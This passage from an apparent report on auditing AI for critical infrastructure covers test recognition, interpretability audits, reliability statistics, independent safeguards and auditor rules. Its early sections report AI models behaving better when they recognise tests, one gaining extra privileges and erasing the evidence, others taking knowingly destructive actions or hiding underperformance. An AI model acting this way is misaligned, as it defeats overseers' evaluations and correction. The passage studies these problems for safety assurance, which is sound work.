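Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to notice a test and behave well during it, and they list this as a next step. Ordinary commercial models already recognise many tests. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of a certain kind of case but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. An assessor who runs 1,000 tests should expect 2 failures instead of the 20 that the true rate would produce. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

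Developers first noticed the problem because models wrote that they might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic then declined to publish full results from one set of staged scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the model often wrote that it recognised the scenarios, and that it probably recognised them in other cases without mentioning it.

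Looking inside a model can help with those other cases. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active in a test designed to provoke blackmail. The researchers then suppressed such representations and repeated their behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and, in some settings, misbehaved more.

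One scenario put the model in charge of equipment at a mine. Its instructions were to maximise production but to put responsible conduct first, and its sensor data showed toxic runoff reaching three villages. Normally the model identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" representation, the model kept prioritising production, even after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning. This is a single transcript, and results vary from run to run, but Anthropic found the same tendency across many scenarios.

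Two results make the finding less alarming. Even with the representations suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than two earlier Claude models did normally, and its ordinary variation in behaviour was only weakly related to how active the representations were. Anthropic adds that the model may not be scheming, since noticing a test could simply remind it of its principles. The reason matters little to an assessor, because the test results overstate how well the model behaves either way. The system card recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluations before release.

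Descriptions of a model's activations give a rough measure of how often it recognizes a test without saying so. For Claude Opus 4.6, they showed signs of recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

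The tool isn't good enough for an auditor to set aside every test that the model recognised. In the example above, doing so would leave 100 tests with 2 failures, which gives the correct rate of 2%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an arbitrary rule, counting a transcript as aware if any one of 50 randomly chosen positions showed signs of recognition. On the blackmail test, the tool also detected less recognition than the model had expressed openly. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests.

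Anthropic's 2026 models also show signs of recognising tests. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model recognises tests at significant rates and does not always put this recognition into words. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

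Developers have also used interpretability tools to examine misconduct. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware that these actions were transgressive. In both cases the conduct was visible in the model's actions, but the internal evidence helped to show that it wasn't an innocent mistake, which matters when deciding how to fix it.

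Internal audits haven't settled how safe these models are. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Training may also have taught a model to behave well only in situations like those it was trained on. In that case, good results in familiar kinds of test may be weak evidence of how the model would behave in a substation, even if it never recognises that it is being tested.

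All of this internal evidence comes from one developer examining its own closed models, so outsiders can't easily repeat it. But the practical lesson, that tests should use realistic inputs, doesn't depend on the exact figures. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had prompts from 11 evaluations rewritten to be more realistic, signs of test recognition fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences were small. A utility can go further than rewriting, because it has years of real switch records, alarm logs and operator questions. It can also run the assistant alongside the present procedure for some months without showing operators its answers. The assistant would then receive the same inputs as in service, so little in them would indicate a test.

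### Planted and natural faults

Blind trials are useful to an assessor only if planted faults resemble the ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier to find. They introduced the faults through brief extra training on one narrow theme, and earlier research has shown that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be more diffuse.

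*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a dictionary fitted to a panel of reference models to explain as much as possible of the audited model's activations, then looks for faults in what is left over. The researchers tested it on two models, planting three objectives in each. The relevant directions in the leftover activations were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the objective was showing as in control cases, and suppressing them removed the behaviour. But this wasn't a blind trial, because the researchers knew what they had planted and fitted a separate dictionary to find each objective. They had also chosen objectives that none of the reference models shared. A natural fault might come from data that many developers use, in which case the reference models could have it too and the method might treat it as normal.

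In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, whereas a model that developed the same strategy on its own might reveal it in its written reasoning. Their red team also chose faults and tests to defeat the auditors, which doesn't happen with accidental faults. So it's unclear whether blind trials overestimate or underestimate how often auditors would find natural faults, and this probably varies by fault.

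Developers have at least one well-documented natural fault for comparison. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations in five such conversations showed that it had selected the other language well before writing any of it, apparently because small cues suggested that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

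This was an engineering error in the training data, not a hidden objective, and anyone could see the symptom. The internal tool helped to trace the cause, much as it had in the 2025 trial. Infrastructure operators may find it most useful for tracing faults that have already appeared, because an investigator who has seen an assistant give a dangerous answer knows which activations to examine, while an auditor looking for unknown faults before installation does not.

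### What carries over to a control room

None of these trials used a control-room task, and the mine scenario was a behavioural test with no planted fault. The trials also mostly tested for bad intentions, but a utility has at least as much reason to worry about ordinary mistakes. A substation assistant might rely on a work order that contradicts the recorded switch position, lose track of a switch when the alarm log is long, or misread one site's naming scheme. These mistakes don't involve deception, so a deception probe has nothing to detect. A description of the model's activations might not help either, because the model may represent the wrong switch position as correct.

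Whether a model can recognise a test should matter less for such mistakes, since a model that misreads a table will probably misread it in a test too. Behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence about these mistakes than about a hidden objective, as long as they cover the conditions that trigger the mistake. Patching can help find those conditions. For example, an auditor could check whether copying the activations for a switch position still changes the answer when the alarm log is ten times its usual length.

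A utility, or several sharing the cost, could run its own trial on an open-weight model. One team might prepare ten versions of the substation assistant, four of them faulty. To make the faults more natural, the team could put realistic errors in the training data, such as mislabelled switch positions from one site, instead of training the bad behaviour directly. It should then confirm that each error produced a fault. Some of the six clean versions should have harmless oddities, because those caused the most trouble in the UK trial. The auditors shouldn't know how many versions are faulty.

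At least two teams should work separately for the same number of hours, one with outputs only and the other with activations as well. A third could have the training records, since searching the training data worked so well on Anthropic's model. Only ten versions would give very rough detection rates, but they could still reveal a large difference between the teams. If the outputs-only team finds as many faults as the others and raises no more false alarms, the utility would probably do better to spend its audit budget on realistic tests.

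## How far a clean audit lowers the chance of failure

A clean audit by a good team might make a serious hidden fault about seven times less likely. That reduction is worth paying for, but it is too small for the most critical functions, which need failure rates thousands of times lower than testing can demonstrate. Engineers have mostly dealt with this problem by designing systems in which no complicated component has to be that reliable.

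### The targets

Engineers who build electronic safety systems generally follow IEC 61508, an international standard with four safety integrity levels (SILs). O'Sullivan, in *Safety integrity levels*, lists the failure rates for each level. The limit is per hour for functions that work continuously, such as holding a pipeline at a set pressure, and per demand for functions that act only in an emergency, such as shutting down a reactor. The table also gives how much failure-free testing would show, with 95% confidence, that a function stays within the highest failure rate its level allows.

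| Level | Failures per hour | Failure-free running needed | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

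Aviation sets a stricter limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allows each type of failure that would normally destroy the aircraft to occur about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from allowing one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, then dividing that among roughly 100 types of failure that could cause one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

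### Why testing cannot reach them

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, an assessor needs a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years

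Testing for very rare failures can take impractically long even with many copies running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 32 years for one input per hour and 1.3 years for one input per day. An operator could shorten this further by testing a small network on thousands of processors at once. The main limit is then the supply of realistic test cases with known right answers. Testing three billion hours of hourly decisions requires three billion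 cases, while ten years of half-hourly grid records contain about 175,000. A simulator can produce more, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a system has run t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will last another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has passed a 1,000-hour test without failing therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000.

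Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system they describe, extending the testing nearly twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

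The standards reflect this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For complex aviation software, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and allows "development assurance" instead, which means disciplined work on requirements, design and verification. The software standard for this is DO-178C, which depends on traceability that neural networks lack.

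### What a clean audit adds

Suppose a utility runs a blind trial and its auditors find all 20 faults that another team planted. The auditors' true detection rate, d, may still be below 100%. Auditors with rate d find all 20 with probability d²⁰, which is about 5% when d is 0.86, so the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 86%.

The same auditors then examine the real model and find nothing. If p is the chance of a serious fault before the audit, and c is the chance that the auditors pass a model with no fault, the chance that a fault remains is

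p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c]

If p is 10% and c is 100%, 100 out of 1,000 such models have a fault, and the auditors miss 14 of them. They pass those 14 and the 900 sound models, so 14 of the 914 models that pass, or 1.5%, have a fault. If the auditors detect only half of the faults, 50 of the 950 models that pass, or about 5%, have a fault.

| Detection rate | Remaining chance if it was 1% before | If it was 10% before | If it was 50% before |
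|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.9% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 13% row roughly matches the success rate of AI agents on Anthropic's model with a hidden objective when they couldn't search its training data. A clean result at that rate is close to worthless. The last row would require auditors to find all of 299 planted faults, and nobody has run a trial of that size.

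The columns matter as much as the rows, and nobody has good data for choosing a column. An assessor who thinks serious faults are rare will get a low estimate whatever the auditors do. A clean audit divides the odds of a fault by c / (1 − d), or about 7 in the example, regardless of the starting probability. A certificate could state this factor and leave each reader to supply the starting probability.

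A clean audit that lowers the chance of a fault by a factor of 7 improves the failure rate by less than the factor of 10 between one safety integrity level (SIL) and the next. Suppose a model with the fault would fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours and a model without it never would. If the chance of the fault is 10% before the audit, the expected rate of dangerous failure is 10% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, at the weak end of SIL 1. After a clean audit it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still SIL 1.

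The 86% figure for detection is probably the better one to use, though it is pessimistic in one respect. An assessor who started with no opinion about the auditors and saw them succeed in 20 out of 20 attempts would put their chance of succeeding next time at 21/22, or about 95%, by a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini also use. That would leave a 0.5% chance of a fault instead of 1.5%. However, the formula's assumptions mostly err in the auditors' favour.

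The biggest assumption is that auditors are as likely to find a real fault as a planted one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that a fault reaches an audit only if the developer has already missed it, so real faults may be harder to find than a random selection. The paper also judges an audit by its worst performance across types of fault, since an attacker would choose the type that auditors handle worst. Small trials provide little evidence by this standard. If the 20 planted faults were five each of four types, finding all five of one type would show only that the detection rate for that type is above 55%. At a 55% rate, a clean audit would lower the chance of a fault of that type from 10% to about 5%.

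The formula also requires c, and the trial can only measure it by including sound models. Without them, an auditor who flagged every model would find all 20 planted faults and appear perfect. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, the auditors wrongly flagged most of the sound models. If auditors pass only 40% of sound models, 14 of the 374 models that pass are faulty, so a model that passes still has a 3.7% chance of having a fault.

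### Adding operating experience

Years of trouble-free service also count for something, and statisticians have a way to combine them with an audit. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the chance a that the software has no serious fault at all. If it does have one, it fails on each demand with some probability q. The chance of surviving n demands is then

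a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink however large n becomes, because software without the fault never fails from it. So evidence that a fault is absent can support a prediction over a very long period, while a short test can't.

Nobody knows q, the rate at which an unknown fault would cause failures. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids guessing it. The assessor states only a and the number of failure-free demands so far, r, and the method finds the q that makes the forecast worst. For a forecast covering another r demands, the worst case is a fault that had roughly an even chance of causing a failure by now. If q were very high, the software would have failed already, and if q were very low, the software would probably survive the next r demands too.

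The next table gives these worst-case forecasts for the audit above, which raised a from 90% to 98.5%. The second column is for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, whose only evidence is the clean record.

| Chance of no failure over | Clean record only | With a = 90% (before the audit) | With a = 98.5% (after it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many demands again | 50% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | 92.7% | 98.9% |
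| Any number | 0% | 90% | 98.5% |

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Flight tests can justify confidence in six months of service with a small fleet, though not in an aircraft type's whole service life. If those six months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet. A utility could introduce a neural network the same way, at one substation, then at five, then at fifty.

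The method has several limits when applied to AI. The value of a is a judgement, and Rushby and colleagues proposed their account as a theory to test with certifiers, not as established practice. Hardly any network is free of all faults. A runway finder, for example, gets some images wrong, so a can only refer to a defined serious fault, such as a hidden trigger, and the assessor has to estimate ordinary errors separately. The later paper *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) helps by extending the method to systems that have failed a few times and by letting the assessor start from a modest statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

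The calculation also treats demands as independent, although a control room may receive a hundred nearly identical ones during the same storm. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that small departures from independence can have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor should eventually become *less* confident as the failure-free record grows. Presumably this is because a long run of successes also fits a system whose successes come in clusters. An assessor who starts with a real chance that the system has no fault avoids this problem, because a success can never count against a fault-free system. This is one of the better arguments for auditing a system before relying on its service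 record.

The record can also be misleading. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that logs which count failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that if a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Any supervised system has this problem. When an operator overrules the substation assistant, somebody has to work out afterwards what would have happened otherwise, and log it.

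Whenever the model changes, r goes back to zero or close to it, so a vendor that updates its model every month may never build up a useful record.

### What more data would not fix

The statistics above would look much better with a thousand planted faults and a decade of service, but an assessor would still have reasons for doubt that no sample size could remove.

Auditors explain only part of a model. The runway study's dictionary left some of the variation unexplained, even in the patches that matter most, and nobody knows what the unexplained part does. It could be noise, or the network could use it to process an unusual runway.

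A failure rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and not at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's figure into the other's. Engineers can cover a range of conditions for a steel beam by overloading it in a test, because a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10. Software has no equivalent of load, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs. Conditions also change after an audit. If a utility replaces its sensors, or operators start asking the assistant about work it never used to cover, the audit's result describes conditions that no longer exist.

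Finally, a correct description of a mechanism does not guarantee how the network will behave on every input. An auditor may find that the answer depends on the switch position in every tested case, but only a proof can rule out some other input overriding the switch.

### Proofs about networks

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. The simplest technique works through the network one layer at a time, calculating a range that must contain each unit's value. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1, then the unit's value must lie between −1 and 2. If the range calculated for the network's output falls within the stated limits, the proof is complete.

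The computed ranges grow too wide. Suppose two units both equal a, a number between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only each unit's range computes a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the final range includes every possible output. Verification programs therefore split the input range into smaller pieces and check each one, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. In 2017, researchers proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Later programs handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether tiny changes to one image can alter the network's answer.

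A proof also needs a precise statement. "If the pressure exceeds 40 bar, the output is open" is precise, so a small valve controller is a good candidate for proof. No one can define mathematically which grids of pixels contain a runway. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a proof about ordinary software applies to a formal description of the system and its environment, and the real environment may not match that description.

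*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding a network can make proofs about it shorter. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer and about 8,300 weights. The researchers worked out that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attended to.

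They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees. They assumed that any part of the network the explanation didn't cover would do as much damage as possible.

| Proof | Use of the explanation | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Treat the network as three separate paths and discount the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
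| Sub-cubic | Use the account of what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is impressive because it needs about four million times less computation than brute force, yet the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof shows how hard it is to turn a good explanation into a strong guarantee. The explanation behind it is correct but incomplete, and by ordinary experimental standards it is very good. Deleting the part of the attention that depends on the order of the numbers left accuracy at 99.9%. But a proof has to allow for the worst that the parts it leaves unexplained could do together, not just what they do in an experiment, and these worst cases compound from one component to the next. Some of the proofs established an accuracy of just 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as the main obstacle.

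*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit and a shorter proof. It cites two later papers that use the method. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses how to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees. An auditor might reasonably use such methods on a small embedded network. The case for using them on the substation assistant is weaker, because its model has 7 billion weights, more than 800,000 times as many as the models Gross and colleagues studied, and its inputs run to thousands of tokens instead of four.

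Size is one limitation. Another is that these proofs concern average accuracy over all inputs, so they don't establish that any particular answer is right. Even the brute-force result leaves about 8 wrong answers in 10,000, and certainty about that error rate doesn't make the network safe enough to control anything dangerous.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

Engineers usually respond by relying less on the model. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on flight systems, states the principle that a system should be designed so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. Chemical plants have long worked this way. O'Sullivan describes a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that acts when the ordinary control system fails.

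Suppose a network sets the pressure in a gas main, and the operator wants dangerous overpressure no more than once in 10 million hours. With no other protection, it would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years, to show that the network meets this target. If an independent trip shuts off the supply at a fixed pressure and fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the network may cause dangerous pressure once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which forty copies would complete in a month. Demonstrating the trip's own reliability takes about 3,000 tests, so both demonstrations are practical.

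Limits on commands do a similar job. A few lines of conventional code between the network and the valve can discard any setting above 40 bar and any change faster than 5% a minute. Engineers can trace those lines to requirements in the ordinary way, without knowing anything about the network's weights. Salako and Muhammad describe a more elaborate arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a "doer" proposes a manoeuvre, a "checker" approves or rejects it, and a simple fallback brings the car to a state of minimal risk. A substation interlock, which physically prevents someone from earthing a live line, is an older version of the same idea. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also pushes designers towards such safeguards.

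The calculation depends entirely on whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Part of the reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

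Testing can't establish whether versions fail independently either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

A second neural network is therefore a poor safeguard for the first, especially if both learned from the same images, because haze that defeats one will probably defeat the other. A mechanical valve is much better, but the network and the trip still mustn't share a pressure sensor, and the network mustn't be able to change the trip's settings. Operators should also watch how often the trip acts. An optimising network might save money by running the main closer to its limit, which would use up the margin the calculation assumed.

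Some hazards don't have a safe state to fall back on. Shutting off a gas main prevents an explosion but leaves homes without heating, and disconnecting part of a power grid is itself the failure the operator wants to avoid. In these cases the fallback is usually an older and less efficient controller, and the operator has to keep it working and keep staff who can use it.

When a model only advises, people provide most of the protection. Suppose the substation assistant wrongly reports a line as isolated in 1 of every 1,000 answers, operators catch nine of ten such mistakes, and the crew's own test misses a live line 1 time in 1,000. At 20 questions a day, a crew would start work on a live line about once in 1,400 years. If operators come to trust the assistant and stop checking, the rate rises to about once in 140 years. If crews also get careless, and their test misses a live line 1 time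 in 10, it rises to about three times every four years. No audit of the model can make up for that loss of human checking, so a utility that installs such an assistant should keep measuring how often and how well its crews test the line.

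## Who may sign the certificate

No qualification yet exists for auditing a model's internals. Existing rules for AI auditors deal mostly with independence and leave skill largely to the auditor's own judgement, but an interpretability audit can fail through many kinds of honest mistake. An infrastructure regulator would therefore need its own test of skill, and blind trials with planted faults are probably the best basis for one.

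### Three kinds of competence

An audit of the substation assistant needs an interpretability researcher, a power engineer and a safety assessor. The researcher designs the patching experiment and knows, for instance, that a badly chosen measure can make an irrelevant component look important. The engineer knows that a line can be live from its far end even when the nearest switch is open, so the test cases must include lines with two sources of supply. The safety assessor works out what depends on the result, and should notice that operators and crews may check less once they trust the assistant.

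Few people have all three skills, because each takes years of practice and people seldom move between the careers. Power engineers and safety assessors mostly learn on real plant under supervision, while interpretability researchers mostly work at AI companies, universities and small research groups. The study of language models' internals is also too new for anyone to have decades of experience in it.

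Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets a stricter standard. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. A frontier developer would need a very large audit team, but the maker of a small fault detector might need only four or five people, which seems reasonable.

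A team has to sign the certificate. The researcher could sign for the experiment, the engineer for the test cases, and the safety assessor for the claim's place in the safety case. One of them also has to take responsibility for how the parts fit together. That should probably be the safety assessor, as long as the researcher can veto any wording that claims more than the experiment supports.

### Testing auditors with planted faults

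Testing laboratories already have a way to check skill, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends many laboratories portions of the same sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and compares their answers. The usual score is

z = (reported value − accepted value) / (allowed standard deviation)

A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one below −3 or above 3 is a failure. If the accepted value is 10 micrograms per litre and the allowed deviation is 0.8, a laboratory that reports 12.6 scores 3.25 and has to find out what went wrong.

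An exam for auditors could use models as its samples. Suppose a team receives 20 small models, ten of them with a planted fault, and isn't told how many are faulty. It passes if it classifies at least 16 correctly. A team that flags every model gets only 10 right. If mistakes on different models are independent, the chances of passing are:

| Models the team classifies correctly in the long run | Passes once | Passes two years running |
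|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 80% | 63% | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

A single exam keeps out guessers but passes about a quarter of mediocre teams, so an annual exam would be much better. The examiner should also report missed faults and false alarms separately, since a nuclear operator and a solar forecaster may want a different balance between the two.

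The examiner should also test skills other than finding faults. The examiner could give the team a finished audit containing a known error, such as a probe that has only learned to recognise a prompt template, and see whether they catch it. In another task, the examiner could request a certificate that the evidence can't support, where the correct answer is to refuse. I expect commercial pressure to make refusing the hardest habit to keep, so the examiner might disguise this task as ordinary paid work.

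 The whole team should sit the exam together, with whatever AI tools it normally uses, because the team is what the utility hires.

The qualification should also cover only particular kinds of claim. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water isn't accredited to measure pesticides, and a team that can find shortcuts in image networks may be very bad at finding hidden objectives. The UK AI Security Institute's auditors, who misclassified most of the models in their trial, would have failed the exam above. If a regulator set that exam today for detecting deliberate underperformance in language models, it might find that nobody qualifies, which would be useful to know before requiring such audits.

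The examiner needs a steady supply of new faulty models, because candidates will share what they find. Small networks take little compute to train, so an examiner can retrain them dozens of times, but large language models take far more. The examiner also shouldn't sell audits or work for vendors.

### What existing rules require

Two California laws from September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate AI auditors most directly. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems. Older rules for people who check safety-critical work are in IEC 61508 for functional safety and DO-178C for aviation.

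| Rule | Covers | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Audits of controls needed to comply with Californian law | The team must collectively have the necessary skills, but there is no exam | Detailed rules on money, jobs and auditing one's own work |
| SB 813 | Voluntary "independent verification organisations" | "Demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks | Required, with criteria to follow |
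| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Knowledge of AI and of management systems | The general impartiality rules for certifiers |
| IEC 61508 | Assessors of electronic safety systems | Competence suited to the task | Greater independence for more dangerous functions |
| DO-178C | Checks on aircraft software | Mostly left to the applicant and the aviation authority | A separate checker for some objectives |

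AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An interpretability audit that a utility commissions for its own safety case would therefore probably not be covered, unless another Californian law required it.

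The independence rules bar an auditor from having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and from evaluating a system that it materially designed or operated. A company that supplied a vendor's deception probe therefore couldn't conduct a covered audit of that probe. People who worked on the subject of an audit for the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with that company during the audit, but the final law dropped an earlier version's ban on taking one in the 12 months afterwards.

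The law has one general clause on competence, about the team's collective knowledge, skills and abilities. Applicants list any certifications they hold and describe the basis for their claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they don't have to demonstrate those methods. The agency may add professional standards later, so it could introduce an exam. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but readers of a certificate may overlook this.

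One provision worth copying requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access.

Business groups objected that the registry was premature. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce testified, according to Citizen Portal, that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 1405* (2025), its analysis of the original bill, that auditing firms already existed and that professional bodies, such as the Institute of Internal Auditors, offered certification. The Chamber's objection had some merit for interpretability audits, because those certification programmes come from auditing and cybersecurity and are unlikely to test whether someone can run a patching experiment.

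SB 813 comes closer to testing skill. By January 2028 the same agency must take steps to select and regulate organisations with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A blind trial would be a natural way to demonstrate expertise, and the working groups could propose one.

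ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. Auditors working under it check an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI through policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore provides no evidence of what its neural network has learned.

IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor for more dangerous functions. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest level, an independent person can do the assessment. SIL 2 calls for an independent person or department, SIL 3 for an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 for an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, novel technology is a reason to choose the more independent option, and a neural network would surely count as novel.

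In aviation, 30 of the 71 objectives at DO-178C's highest level require independence, which mostly means that someone other than the author checks the work. The checker can work for the same company. The FAA delegates some approvals to manufacturers' own engineers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals chosen for this role. The FAA also appoints individual engineers who may approve data only in named disciplines, such as structures or engines. A regulator could make similar appointments for interpretability, each limited to the methods and types of model on which the person has passed a test.

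### Assurance levels and an overseer of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed plan for an AI auditing profession. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can provide. AALs are unrelated to the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
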